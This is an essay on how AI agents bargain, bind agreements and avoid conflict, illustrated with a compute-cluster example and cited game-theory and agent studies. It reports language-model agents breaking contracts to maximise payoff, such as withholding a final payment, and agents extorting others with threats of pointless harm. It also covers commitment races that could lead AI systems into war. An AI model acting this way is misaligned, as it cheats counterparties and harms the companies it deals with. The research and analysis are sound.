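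*Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) makes a similar point about markets in which buyers and sellers both have private information. Its scheme needs only one public number. Suppose seller A's minimum is 20, 60 or 90 and buyer B's value is 40, 70 or 100, with each side's options numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the true values are 60 and 100, their numbers are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. An independent source who knows the true values announces only the remainder after dividing this sum by 3, which is 0. If A falsely reports 90, the sum becomes 4 and the remainder becomes 1, so the market cancels the trade. Any lie by one agent changes the remainder, but two lies that offset each other would go unnoticed. In a large market the announced number reveals very little about anyone, although with only two agents each can use it to work out the other's value.

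The source must have evidence other than the reports, such as audits or platform records. Vaccari proves that without such evidence, no procedure can both accept all honest reports and catch the false ones. The operator of a cluster has logs of delays but no record of what those delays cost B's company, so the operator could not calculate the remainder.

Secure hardware can keep evidence private, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence is true. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes running both sides' agents inside a protected part of a processor, which releases only the outcome, so that an inventor can try to sell a secret invention without giving it away first. This works well because the buyer's agent can examine the invention itself inside the protected area. A reservation price, by contrast, is only a number, and if both companies enter shaded figures, the hardware will run the sealed-offer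 game on those figures.

A could also reassure B by proving how it will use what B reveals. According to *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), such evidence can distinguish a seller's real restraint from promises, but only within a clearly defined boundary. For example, a proof that A's agent always trades at the midpoint doesn't stop A's company from saving B's figure and using it next month.

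The companies are more likely to have documents that put a limit on a value than ones that prove it exactly. If B could rent other machines for 70, it could show A a signed quote, and A would know not to ask for more. A could show a contract with a penalty for late results, which would support a high minimum. Each side will show the evidence that moves the price in its favour and withhold the rest. But if quotes are easy to get and B shows none, A can infer that B probably has no cheap alternative.

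## How agents make agreements binding

Suppose A and B agree, despite their secrets, that B will pay 80 and A will wait. One of them still has to act first. If B pays at eleven o'clock and A runs the job at noon anyway, A's company has the 80 as well as the 60 from the peak hour, and B's company is down 180. If B is to pay after A waits, B can keep its money, and A's company has given up 60 for nothing. An agent that expects this won't go first, so the job runs and the companies lose the 40 that the agreement would have saved them.

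The danger grows when one side must invest before the deal can start. Suppose A's company must spend 50 to rewrite the job so that it can run at night, after which waiting costs only another 10. The total cost is still 60, which a price of 80 would cover. But once the company has spent the 50, it would accept any price over 10 rather than run the job at noon, and B can reopen the talks. Even if the agents then split the remaining gain evenly, the price falls to 55 and A's company loses 5 overall. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it will not rewrite the job.

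Agents can reduce the risk by carrying out the agreement in small steps. If A can start the job at any moment, B could pay 8 for every six minutes of quiet, and neither side could lose much more than one instalment. Making so many payments would be too much trouble for people but easy for software. Small steps do not help with the rewriting, which A's company has to pay for all at once, and B still has a reason to skip the last instalment.

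### Why an agent's promise is weak

People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose B pays in advance every night and stops dealing with A for good if A ever cheats. Cheating once gains A 60 and costs it the 20 it would have made on each later deal. If the chance of another night is always δ, those later deals are worth

20 × δ / (1 − δ),

which reaches 60 when δ is 0.75. A therefore has a reason to keep its word only if it expects at least three more deals on average.

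This calculation assumes that B will recognise A tomorrow. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. A's company could shut the agent down after a breach and start a copy under a new name the same evening. If B offers the copy the usual terms, the breach goes unpunished. B could demand a deposit from every new name, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

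A record can also mislead even if the agent keeps its name. If A's company swaps the underlying model or edits the instructions, B can infer little from a year of kept promises about what the agent will do tonight. Tying the record to the company reduces both problems, because a company can't replace itself as easily.

### What each safeguard needs to observe

| Safeguard | What somebody has to observe | What happens to a cheat | Main limit |
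|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | future partners see past conduct and know whose it was | others refuse to deal | a new name wipes the record |
| Escrow | a third party holding the money sees whether the promised act took place | the cheat loses the money held | covers only the sum deposited |
| Self-executing code | a data feed reports the act in a form the code can test | the code moves the money at once | can't judge a vague promise |
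| Court | a judge can establish afterwards what the parties promised and did | the principal pays damages | often costs more than the claim is worth |

Escrow suits the cluster. B deposits 80 with the operator, who pays it to A if the log shows that the job did not run at noon and otherwise returns it to B. A then gets 80 for waiting and only 60 for running the job. Escrow also protects A's company while it rewrites the job, because B can no longer lower the price. But this protection depends on who reports the outcome. If the operator releases the money only when B confirms that it had a quiet hour, B can offer to confirm in exchange for half of the money.

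The deposit must be larger if breaches are hard to detect. Suppose A can disguise its job so that the log reveals it only half the time. A gains 60 by running the job and loses the payment of 80 half the time, an expected loss of 40, so it cheats. If A must also deposit 40 of its own, the expected loss rises to 60 and A no longer gains by cheating.

With self-executing code, the parties no longer have to trust someone to release the money, but they still have to trust the log, because a program that pays when the job "did not run" relies on a data feed to determine whether it ran. Courts can handle less precise promises and hear evidence from several sources, but nobody would sue over 80 for a single night. The law also might not recognise a contract between two agents at all.

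*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these devices among language-model agents. Six models played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, and without any safeguard they did so throughout. The researchers then added repeated play with the same partner, reputation with changing partners, contracts, or a mediator. The mediator is a third party that announces a plan in advance and follows it on behalf of any player that delegates its decision. On the cluster, it could pay A and hold back the job if both agents delegated, but pay nothing if only B did.

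Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners varied, which is a problem for markets where agents deal with strangers. Reputation systems also need more information than a count of broken promises. When an agent refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, the refusal goes on its own record, and anyone who cannot see whom it refused may mistake the punishment for cheating.

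### A contract as a change in the payoffs

A contract changes what each agent gains from its own choices. Suppose both agents now have a large batch job, neither has a right to a quiet hour, and each job gains its owner 60 at noon and costs the other company 100. Each agent gains 60 by running its job, whatever the other does, so both jobs run and each company loses 40. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If the agents sign a contract under which anyone who runs a job at noon pays the other 80, running a job loses its owner 20 instead of gaining 60.

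| Who runs at noon | Without the contract (A, B) | With the contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| only A | 60, −100 | −20, −20 |
| only B | −100, 60 | −20, −20 |
| both | −40, −40 | −40, −40 |

With the contract, each agent does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other's goodwill.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea to games that last many steps. A contract in this model is a rule, agreed before play, that fixes how much reward passes between the agents in each state of the game after each action. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium without empty threats, the agents' behaviour maximises their total reward.

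In the model, which first appeared in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes the contract and the other can only accept or refuse, so the proposer takes the whole gain. In the example, A could add a fee of almost 40 that B pays on signing. B would end up with about −40, as it would without a contract, and A with almost 40. The proposer keeps everything above what the other agent needs to accept, so it does best when the total is as large as possible, which makes the result efficient as well as lopsided.

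The proof also requires that everyone can observe the full state of the game and that the agents can write any transfer they need into a contract. If the cluster capped transfers at 50, running alone would still yield 60 − 50 = 10, and the dilemma would remain. Haupt and colleagues also show that a wider choice of contracts raises total reward even when agents see only part of the state, which is a weaker result than full efficiency. Their simulated agents learn by trial and error, so a wider choice also gives them more contracts to try before they find a good one. They developed a training method to ease this search and tested it on simulated traffic, pollution and shared resources.

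### When both sides can make binding offers

The result can reverse if each side can bind itself to offers without the other's consent. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie 2000; journal version 2005), players can promise each other payments that depend on what everyone does. Everybody knows all the payoffs, the offers cost nothing to make, and a court enforces them. This is about as close to Coase's frictionless world as a model can get, yet the outcome is often inefficient.

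Their main example applies to the cluster if we change the labels. A's and B's companies can each pay 5 for a unit of shared storage. The first unit is worth 4 to each company, and the second is worth another 3.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither company contributes on its own, although both would be better off if both did. Each could promise the other 2 for contributing, which would make contributing worthwhile for both. But these promises are not an equilibrium, because either company could gain by changing its own. If B promises 2, A can instead offer B slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including A's own. A then prefers not to contribute, because it would have to give back just over half of the 2 it received from B. B still contributes, because A's payment just covers its loss of 1.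 A ends up with nearly 3 and B with almost nothing, so together they get 3 instead of the 4 they would get if both contributed.

Jackson and Wilkie show that, with two players, an outcome can survive only if it gives each player at least what that player could secure if it alone could make offers. Here that amount is 3 for each player. Contributing together fails this test because it yields a total of 4, which is too little to give both players 3.

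Jackson and Wilkie confirm that Coase was right when only one party harms the other, as in the original conflict between A's job and B's service. The efficient deal survives there, and it also survives in some two-sided conflicts. In another of their examples, a player who contributes loses 1 and the other player gains 3, regardless of what the other player does, and both contribute. The two batch jobs at noon have this structure, so their contract survives too. The storage example differs because a second unit is worth less than the first, which gives each company more reason to let the other one pay.

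Adding a third party makes a promised penalty harder to cancel. If A promises to pay B 1,000 for breaking a plan, B can cancel the penalty by promising to pay the 1,000 back. If A promises 1,000 each to B and an outsider, B would have to promise A 2,000 to cancel the penalty while receiving only 1,000. Jackson and Wilkie show that with at least three players, binding offers can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. The third player can be an escrow agent with no other interest in the outcome. This fails if B and the escrow agent collude, so the escrow agent needs a reputation of its own.

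Another remedy is a contract that forbids further side deals, which a platform could offer by ignoring any payment promise outside the signed contract. Having agents take turns making offers may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers keep more efficient outcomes stable than simultaneous ones, although Jackson and Wilkie thought the timing made little difference. According to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players who take turns committing to small payments can reach any outcome that maximises their total payoff and leaves everyone better off than an equilibrium of the original game. The proofs assume that players know each other's payoffs, and it is unclear whether the result holds when they don't. Designers should therefore treat binding commitments as only part of what agents need to reach good outcomes, especially since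 an agent can also bind itself to a threat.

### Coded contracts and written ones

Language models can negotiate their own contracts, which raises the practical question of what form those contracts should take. Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench, a test in which two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each gets two green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

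In the main version, agents promise to pay for some of their partner's later moves and can break the promise when the move comes. Without contracts, they failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Before play, the agents could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

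- **Coded trading contract:** a list of squares and who pays for them. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- **Natural-language trading contract:** the negotiation transcript itself. A separate model reads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- **Coded points contract:** an agreement to hand over up to 20 points when a player reaches the goal.

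Wyse and colleagues ran six models on 80 boards, with each model playing a copy of itself. Coded trading contracts raised the agents' joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded trading contracts and 61% without any contract. Natural-language contracts led to worse results than no contract, with both players finishing in 46% of games.

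Coded and natural-language trading contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per player, so their terms did not cause the difference in results. Each player needed two squares, so agents had to make further trades during the game. They proposed 3.0 such trades per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, but proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When agents turned down a trade, they said the contract made it unnecessary 74% of the time in coded games and 94% of the time in natural-language games. A long, friendly conversation may leave agents with the impression that everything has been settled, whereas a list of one or two squares lets them count what is missing. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

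The type of contract also affected who gained. On boards where only one player needed help, coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the score of the stronger player, which rarely used its position to demand more. Points contracts were often very unequal, and in 39% of cases on these boards, only one player received any points from the other. It seems easier to press an advantage when bargaining over a single number than over squares.

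All six models, including GPT-4.1 and two Llama models, dated from 2025 and were well behind the frontier when the study appeared. Most played each board only once per contract type. One Llama model reached 0.97 of the maximum joint score without a contract, so better agents may have less to gain from contracts in a game this simple. Each model also played only with copies of itself, and shared habits may make a partner easier to predict.

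### Contracts that nobody enforces

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested much newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) without enforcing the contracts. A customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change, stock spoils and some orders arrive incomplete. Only the caterer sees these problems, and neither side can renegotiate.

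The agents signed a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing could go wrong, the contracts were fairly efficient. But in one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and conceded as the deadline approached generally did better. The models left out clauses to handle foreseeable trouble, for example by moving a missed delivery to the following week or reducing the next payment.

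To study separately whether agents carry out their contracts, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 prepared contracts and a partner that kept its side of the contract until the agent broke a term. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. It ended with $366 on average, compared with $344 for a program that complied. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%. Bad luck explains little of this, because a program that tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games. The models also broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

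These rates are unsurprising given the problem of who performs first. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own payoff, and a customer who faces no consequences after the last delivery does that by not paying. When the instructions prohibited breaking the contract first or mentioned future dealings, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents generally earned less. A company can instruct its agent to be honest, but its trading partners can't see the instructions, and the company would generally earn more by leaving that one out. Holding the last payment in escrow would protect the caterer regardless of how the customer's agent was instructed.

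### What the contract leaves out

The missing clauses are harder to fix. When Sajja and colleagues told the negotiators to include provisions for things going wrong, they did, but the contracts were hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. A clause has to address the right problem, so the agent has to think through how the next 11 weeks might go.

Cheaper drafting alone is unlikely to produce complete contracts, even if an agent charges a hundredth of a lawyer's fee. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes work by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, who separate the cost of drafting (foreseeing contingencies and putting them into words) from the later cost of proving a breach. They find that even a tiny drafting cost makes it best to specify only a limited number of contingencies and permit many actions within each. The cost of proof, however large, does not have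 this effect.

Extra clauses can also cause disputes. If A and B agree that the price rises to 95 when A has an urgent deadline, A may cite 95 as the fair price in the next emergency, even if it doesn't involve a deadline. Without the clause, they might have settled on 80 again.

Somebody then has to decide what the contract means in a case it doesn't cover. Self-executing code can't, because it only carries out the terms it has. Wyse and colleagues suggest that coded contracts, the most successful in their game, may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome. The judge could be the cluster's operator or a language model, like the one that judged the natural-language contracts in CT-Bench. The agents should choose the judge before they sign, because after something has gone wrong, each will prefer whoever is likely to rule in its favor.

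Human judges draw on more than the text of a contract. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts AI Alignment*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that people filled gaps in contracts with shared norms long before they had case law. On this account, lawyers who study the same cases mainly learn what other lawyers would think of a decision, so the parties can roughly predict how a judge will treat a situation the contract doesn't cover. Agents from different developers would need something similar, or each would have to guess how the other's judge reasons.

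Suppose the cluster contract requires A to stay idle from noon until one, but the operator's maintenance moves the rush of customers to two o'clock. A waits at noon, runs its job at two and collects its 80, while B's service slows down and loses 100. The code detects no breach because A was idle at the agreed time. A judge could rule that A should have waited at two instead, but only if B's agent had written down that it was paying for A to stay idle during the rush, whatever time that came.

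## Why agents may fight although a deal would suit both

A judge can settle a dispute between A and B only if somebody can enforce the ruling. Otherwise, an agent that can't get what it wants through a deal may try to take it by force. Suppose both companies claim the same reserved block of machines, worth 100 to either of them, and the operator won't intervene. The agents can fight by cancelling each other's jobs and flooding the queue until one gives up. A would win with probability 0.6. Each company would lose work worth 10, whoever wins.

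A fight is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both companies therefore do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The range is 20 wide because a peaceful split saves the 20 that the fight would cost them in total.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this model to ask why states ever go to war. War always destroys something of value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would have preferred. Fearon argued that many standard explanations, such as that each side expected to gain from fighting or that no higher authority stood in the way, don't explain why the two sides failed to settle. He found three that do: the sides hide what they know, they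 cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or they cannot divide the thing they want.

### Hidden strength and hidden costs

If A and B are each 90% sure of winning, each expects 80 from a fight, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon points out that rational opponents could compare what they know and correct their estimates, so optimism alone does not explain why they fight. They don't share what they know because each gains by bluffing or by keeping its plans secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Russia would not have believed a Japanese boast, and revealing how Japan intended to attack would have ruined the plan. A would have the same problem if it had found a flaw in the cluster's scheduler, because showing B the flaw would prove A's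 strength but also let B have it fixed.

A fight can also start when the agents agree on who would win. Suppose A doesn't know what fighting would cost B, and any figure from 0 to 40 is equally likely. A seizes part of the block, and B either accepts the loss or fights. B would always let A have 60, but A gets the most on average, 65.6, by taking 75, even though B then fights 37.5% of the time. B can't prevent this by announcing that it doesn't mind a fight, because it would say so whatever its cost. To be convincing, B has to do something it would avoid if fighting cost it more, and Fearon notes that such actions often create a real risk of war.

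The provable claims discussed earlier could help here if B can document its costs. They help less when an agent needs to prove its strength, since a method of attack often stops working once the other side has seen it.

### Deals that one side would later break

Two agents that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A can expect 65 from attacking first and B can expect 45, so a peaceful split would have to give them 110 in total to deter both, and there is only 100 to divide. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a fight they started at the same moment, but each would gain by breaking the agreement first. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of safe deals, which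 makes other obstacles harder to overcome. On a cluster, the operator could reduce the advantage by delaying every cancellation for a few minutes, so that no agent can wipe out another's jobs before the other can respond.

A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the block earns 100 in each of the next three months, and the winner of a fight keeps it for the rest of that time. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110. But A's company will install a stronger model next month, which will raise A's chance of winning to 0.95. B would then expect 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0 from a fight, so A could take everything. Even if A gave B all of the first month's earnings, B would get only 100 by not fighting, so it attacks now. Both companies would do better if B received 40 every month, but A would have no reason to keep paying once it was stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side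 fights because it fears the settlement it would have to accept later.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) draws on this work to look for ways to prevent conflict between very capable AI systems. In a comment on the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton stresses that shifting power can cause war even when both sides have complete information and can divide the stakes. Such shifts could be more frequent among software agents, since a company can replace its agent's model overnight. An escrow account run by software could remedy this by paying B its 40 each month, provided that A can't seize the account too.

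Fearon finds the third explanation, indivisible stakes, less convincing. Two sides that can't divide something can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. States often find such arrangements politically impossible. In 1870, for example, nobody seems to have proposed that two princes take turns on the Spanish throne. Software agents can easily take turns or toss a coin, so indivisibility should rarely make them fight. They still need some assurance that the loser will accept the result.

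### Causing trouble in order to be paid

An agent may also threaten damage purely for money. Suppose the cluster's rules let A run jobs whenever it likes, but A's company has nothing to run at the peak hour. A schedules a large job anyway, then offers to cancel it for a payment. Running the job would cost A 5 in fees, earn A nothing and slow B's service, which would cost B 100. A wants only the payment, whereas in the original conflict it wanted to run its job whether or not B could pay. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out.

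If both agents assume that the job will run unless they make a deal, Nash's rule sets the price at 47.5, which A's company earns without producing anything. B could refuse to pay, since A would lose 5 by running the job. But B can't easily tell whether the job is worthless or worth 60, and A may run it once to show that it carries out its threats.

This extortion fails if B has the right to an undisturbed service, because A would then need B's permission to start the job and would pay nothing for permission to do useless work. If A has the right to run jobs, it can demand money for cancelling any job that would hurt B, including jobs it invented just to get paid. Even if the final schedule stays the same, as Coase assumed of the herd, A spends effort inventing harmful jobs and B spends effort detecting them. Sometimes the schedule does change, because B refuses to pay and the job runs.

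The earlier rule that let B stop A's job for a set price of 60 invites even more abuse. A could schedule a worthless job every night and collect 60 without bargaining. The operator would have to limit compensation to jobs that A could show were real. B's right to be left alone invites a milder abuse. B could set up a fragile service with no customers just to charge A for permission to run a valuable job. The operator could prevent that by protecting only services with real traffic.

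### Two demands that collide

An agent can also seek a larger share by making itself unable to back down. In the original contest over the block of machines, with a single payoff of 100, suppose A and B would normally settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. Before the talks, A could hand the negotiation to a program that nobody can change and that accepts nothing below 68. B would get 32 by giving in and 30 by fighting, so it would give in. B could do the same and demand 48, leaving A with 52.

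| Who makes a binding demand | A's company gets | B's company gets |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 60 | 40 |
| only A, for 68 | 68 | 32 |
| only B, for 48 | 52 | 48 |
| both, so they fight | 50 | 30 |

Each demand succeeds if only one agent makes it, but if both do, the demands add up to 116, so the agents fight. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the equilibrium where each agent randomises without seeing the other's choice, each binds itself 80% of the time, so they fight 64% of the time. They fight this often because giving in leaves either company only 2 better off than fighting.

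Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how the advantage of committing first can lead to disaster. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins as long as the other driver notices in time. An agent that cares only about future consequences will similarly tend to yield to any firm commitment it learns about. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, even if it has not yet thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

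Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may not foresee this and choose safer commitments, because the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal the danger. He isn't reassured that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, since people struggle to bind themselves for life, while a program might do it by changing its own code. He thinks this possibility deserves attention but is not certain that it is a big problem.

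A research agenda published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler version in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A commitment that lapses when the demands clash invites exploitation. If A's program drops to 52 whenever B has bound itself, B will always bind itself. The cluster's operator could instead accept binding demands one at a time and publish each before taking the next. That would prevent the clash, but the agent with the faster connection would get the larger share.

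The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent system could avoid a commitment race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposal might work in a narrower way, by keeping a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

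### Making a breakdown less costly

If companies can't keep their agents from making incompatible demands, they may still be able to avoid the fight. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to agents' instructions that leave none of the parties they represent worse off, no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained.

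On the cluster, the two companies could agree that if both agents make binding demands, the operator will hold a lottery instead of letting them fight. A gets the block with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, as in a fight, but neither company loses the 10. While bargaining, however, each agent must act as though its company would lose 10 in the lottery too. The agents face the same figures as before, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. They clash just as often, but a clash now leaves A with 60 and B with 40 on average, instead of 50 and 30.

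The imaginary cost is necessary to protect both companies. If A treated the lottery as free, it would expect 60 from a clash and only 52 from giving in, so it would never give in. B's company, which might have got 48 before because A backed down, would then get only 40 on average. Each company also has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, A's company could tell its agent to fight while B's agent was waiting for a lottery.

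In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send an army to claim it, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, but to treat competing claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same choices as before, but if both claim the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

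This reasoning rests on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never choose an action that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and taking such actions away doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

Neither assumption requires the companies to predict how the bargaining will go, and they may not agree on a prediction. Such disagreement often rules out a fixed split, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If A's company expects to get 68 and B's expects to get 48, no division of 100 looks like an improvement to both. Each company may also falsely claim to expect its favourite outcome. The lottery avoids disagreement over predictions because it improves on a fight and leaves every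 other outcome unchanged.

Sometimes one principal can make the improvement without the other changing its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, which the second robot manages. The first robot would always gain by stealing, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's goals so that it still chooses between projects as before. The second robot can then safely allow free access, and both owners gain.

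Changing an agent's goals may be hard to do credibly, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld study methods that change the consequences instead. The agents make symbolic moves, such as writing down a demand, and their principals commit in advance to what will follow from each combination. In the cluster example, two clashing demands must still leave A with 50 and B with 30, or the agents would bargain differently. After a clash, the companies could therefore share the block peacefully and give the 20 they save to an outsider who paid them in advance for the right to it. If the outsider expects a clash 64% of the time, that right is worth 12.8. The companies keep this payment whatever happens, so both gain.

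Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that schemes with outside bettors can work in nearly any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments between the players, produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods. On the cluster, the outsider would still risk A and B taking its money and then secretly arranging never to clash.

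### Would companies agree to it?

A company that knows a clash will do little harm may tell its agent to demand more. B's company might then refuse to take part, because it expects A's demand to rise from 68 to 75. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent could reassure the other side by making the same demand whether or not that side takes part. To check this, B would need to know what A's program would have demanded if B had made the opposite choice.

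*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that make their usual demands and renegotiate only if those demands clash. According to the Center, each agent would choose such a program under certain assumptions, and no agent would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. On the cluster, A would get at least 52 and B at least 32. But the result assumes each agent believes that others won't bargain harder against it for taking part, and the Center wants to examine that assumption further.

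The parties must also choose among the possible improvements. After a clash, splits of 68–32 and 52–48 would both be better for everyone than a fight, but the agents could still fight over which to adopt. Oesterheld has raised the deeper objection that an arrangement can be better than the default without being the best choice. A's company might prefer a third option, such as telling its agent never to give in.

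A reader of the agenda objected that capable agents would solve the problem without help by adopting a policy that makes threats against them pointless. The Center replied that the other side may have committed itself before it learned of that policy. The Center expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out. Even a sensible safety rule might rule them out. If developers forbade an AI system to change its goals without human approval, it couldn't adopt a protective goal in a crisis when nobody was available to approve it.

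### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested one kind of safe Pareto improvement, called a surrogate goal. Running the nuisance job costs A 5 credits. Suppose B's company tells its agent to care just as much about A burning 5 of its own credits. A can then threaten to burn the credits instead and is just as likely to be paid. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B's company loses nothing. The surrogate goal prevents the damage from threats but does not reduce the number that succeed. An enforceable right to be left alone would protect B better.

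The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In the first version of one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours about his business. In the second, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions, without caring about burned money in other situations.

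Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure had the fewest side effects because situations without such a threat reach the model unchanged.

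These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now far behind the frontier. They also tested only how the target responds. A surrogate goal protects B's company only if A believes it is real and switches to the harmless threat, but no live opponent had to make that choice in the experiments. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since begun testing whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

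In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before running the main experiment. If B's agent had the same weakness, A would not need a job that slowed B's service, because it could demand money by threatening to do something that B's company would never notice.

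## Bargaining among many agents

So far A's job has harmed only B. On a cluster with 300 jobs, a large job is more likely to slow several services at once. Suppose it slows ten, and each loses 10. The total harm is still 100 and A would accept 60, so the job should wait. But if A waits, all ten services run at full speed, including any that paid nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. Economists call this free riding. If too many do it, the rest can't raise the 60, and the job runs.

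A different problem arises when one buyer needs many sellers. Suppose ten smaller jobs slow B's service, and it recovers only if all ten wait. Each owner would accept 6, and the quiet hour is worth 100 to B. If nine owners have agreed to wait for 8 each, B has committed 72 and the tenth can ask for up to 28. If B has already paid the nine and can't get its money back, the tenth can ask for almost 100. Economists use the term "holdout" for an owner that withholds consent to get more money. Every owner would like to agree last, so the talks may never finish.

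Agents can write to ten parties as easily as to one, but this doesn't prevent free riding or holdouts. A free rider declines a request it has read because it expects to benefit anyway. A holdout knows the terms but waits because the last party to sign can demand the most.

Better contracts help with free riding, but they can give each agent a veto. The ten services could each promise to pay A 7 on condition that all ten pay. No service could then ride free, because its refusal would cancel the deal. But each service could also threaten to refuse unless the others paid its share.

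### Staying out of the talks

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (working paper 1997, journal article 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that bargaining is voluntary only if people can also stay out of it. In their two-stage model, each person first decides separately whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without friction.

Suppose A asks the ten services for 65. At least seven must take part, since six would gain only 60 between them. If exactly seven do, each pays about 9.3 for a benefit of 10, and A waits. None of the seven wants to leave, because the other six would then buy nothing. The three outsiders get the full 10 for free, so every service would rather be one of them. If each service expects the others to stay away, all ten stay away, and that outcome is just as stable. In a third equilibrium, each service decides at random and takes part about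 16% of the time. Seven or more take part on only about one night in 4,000.

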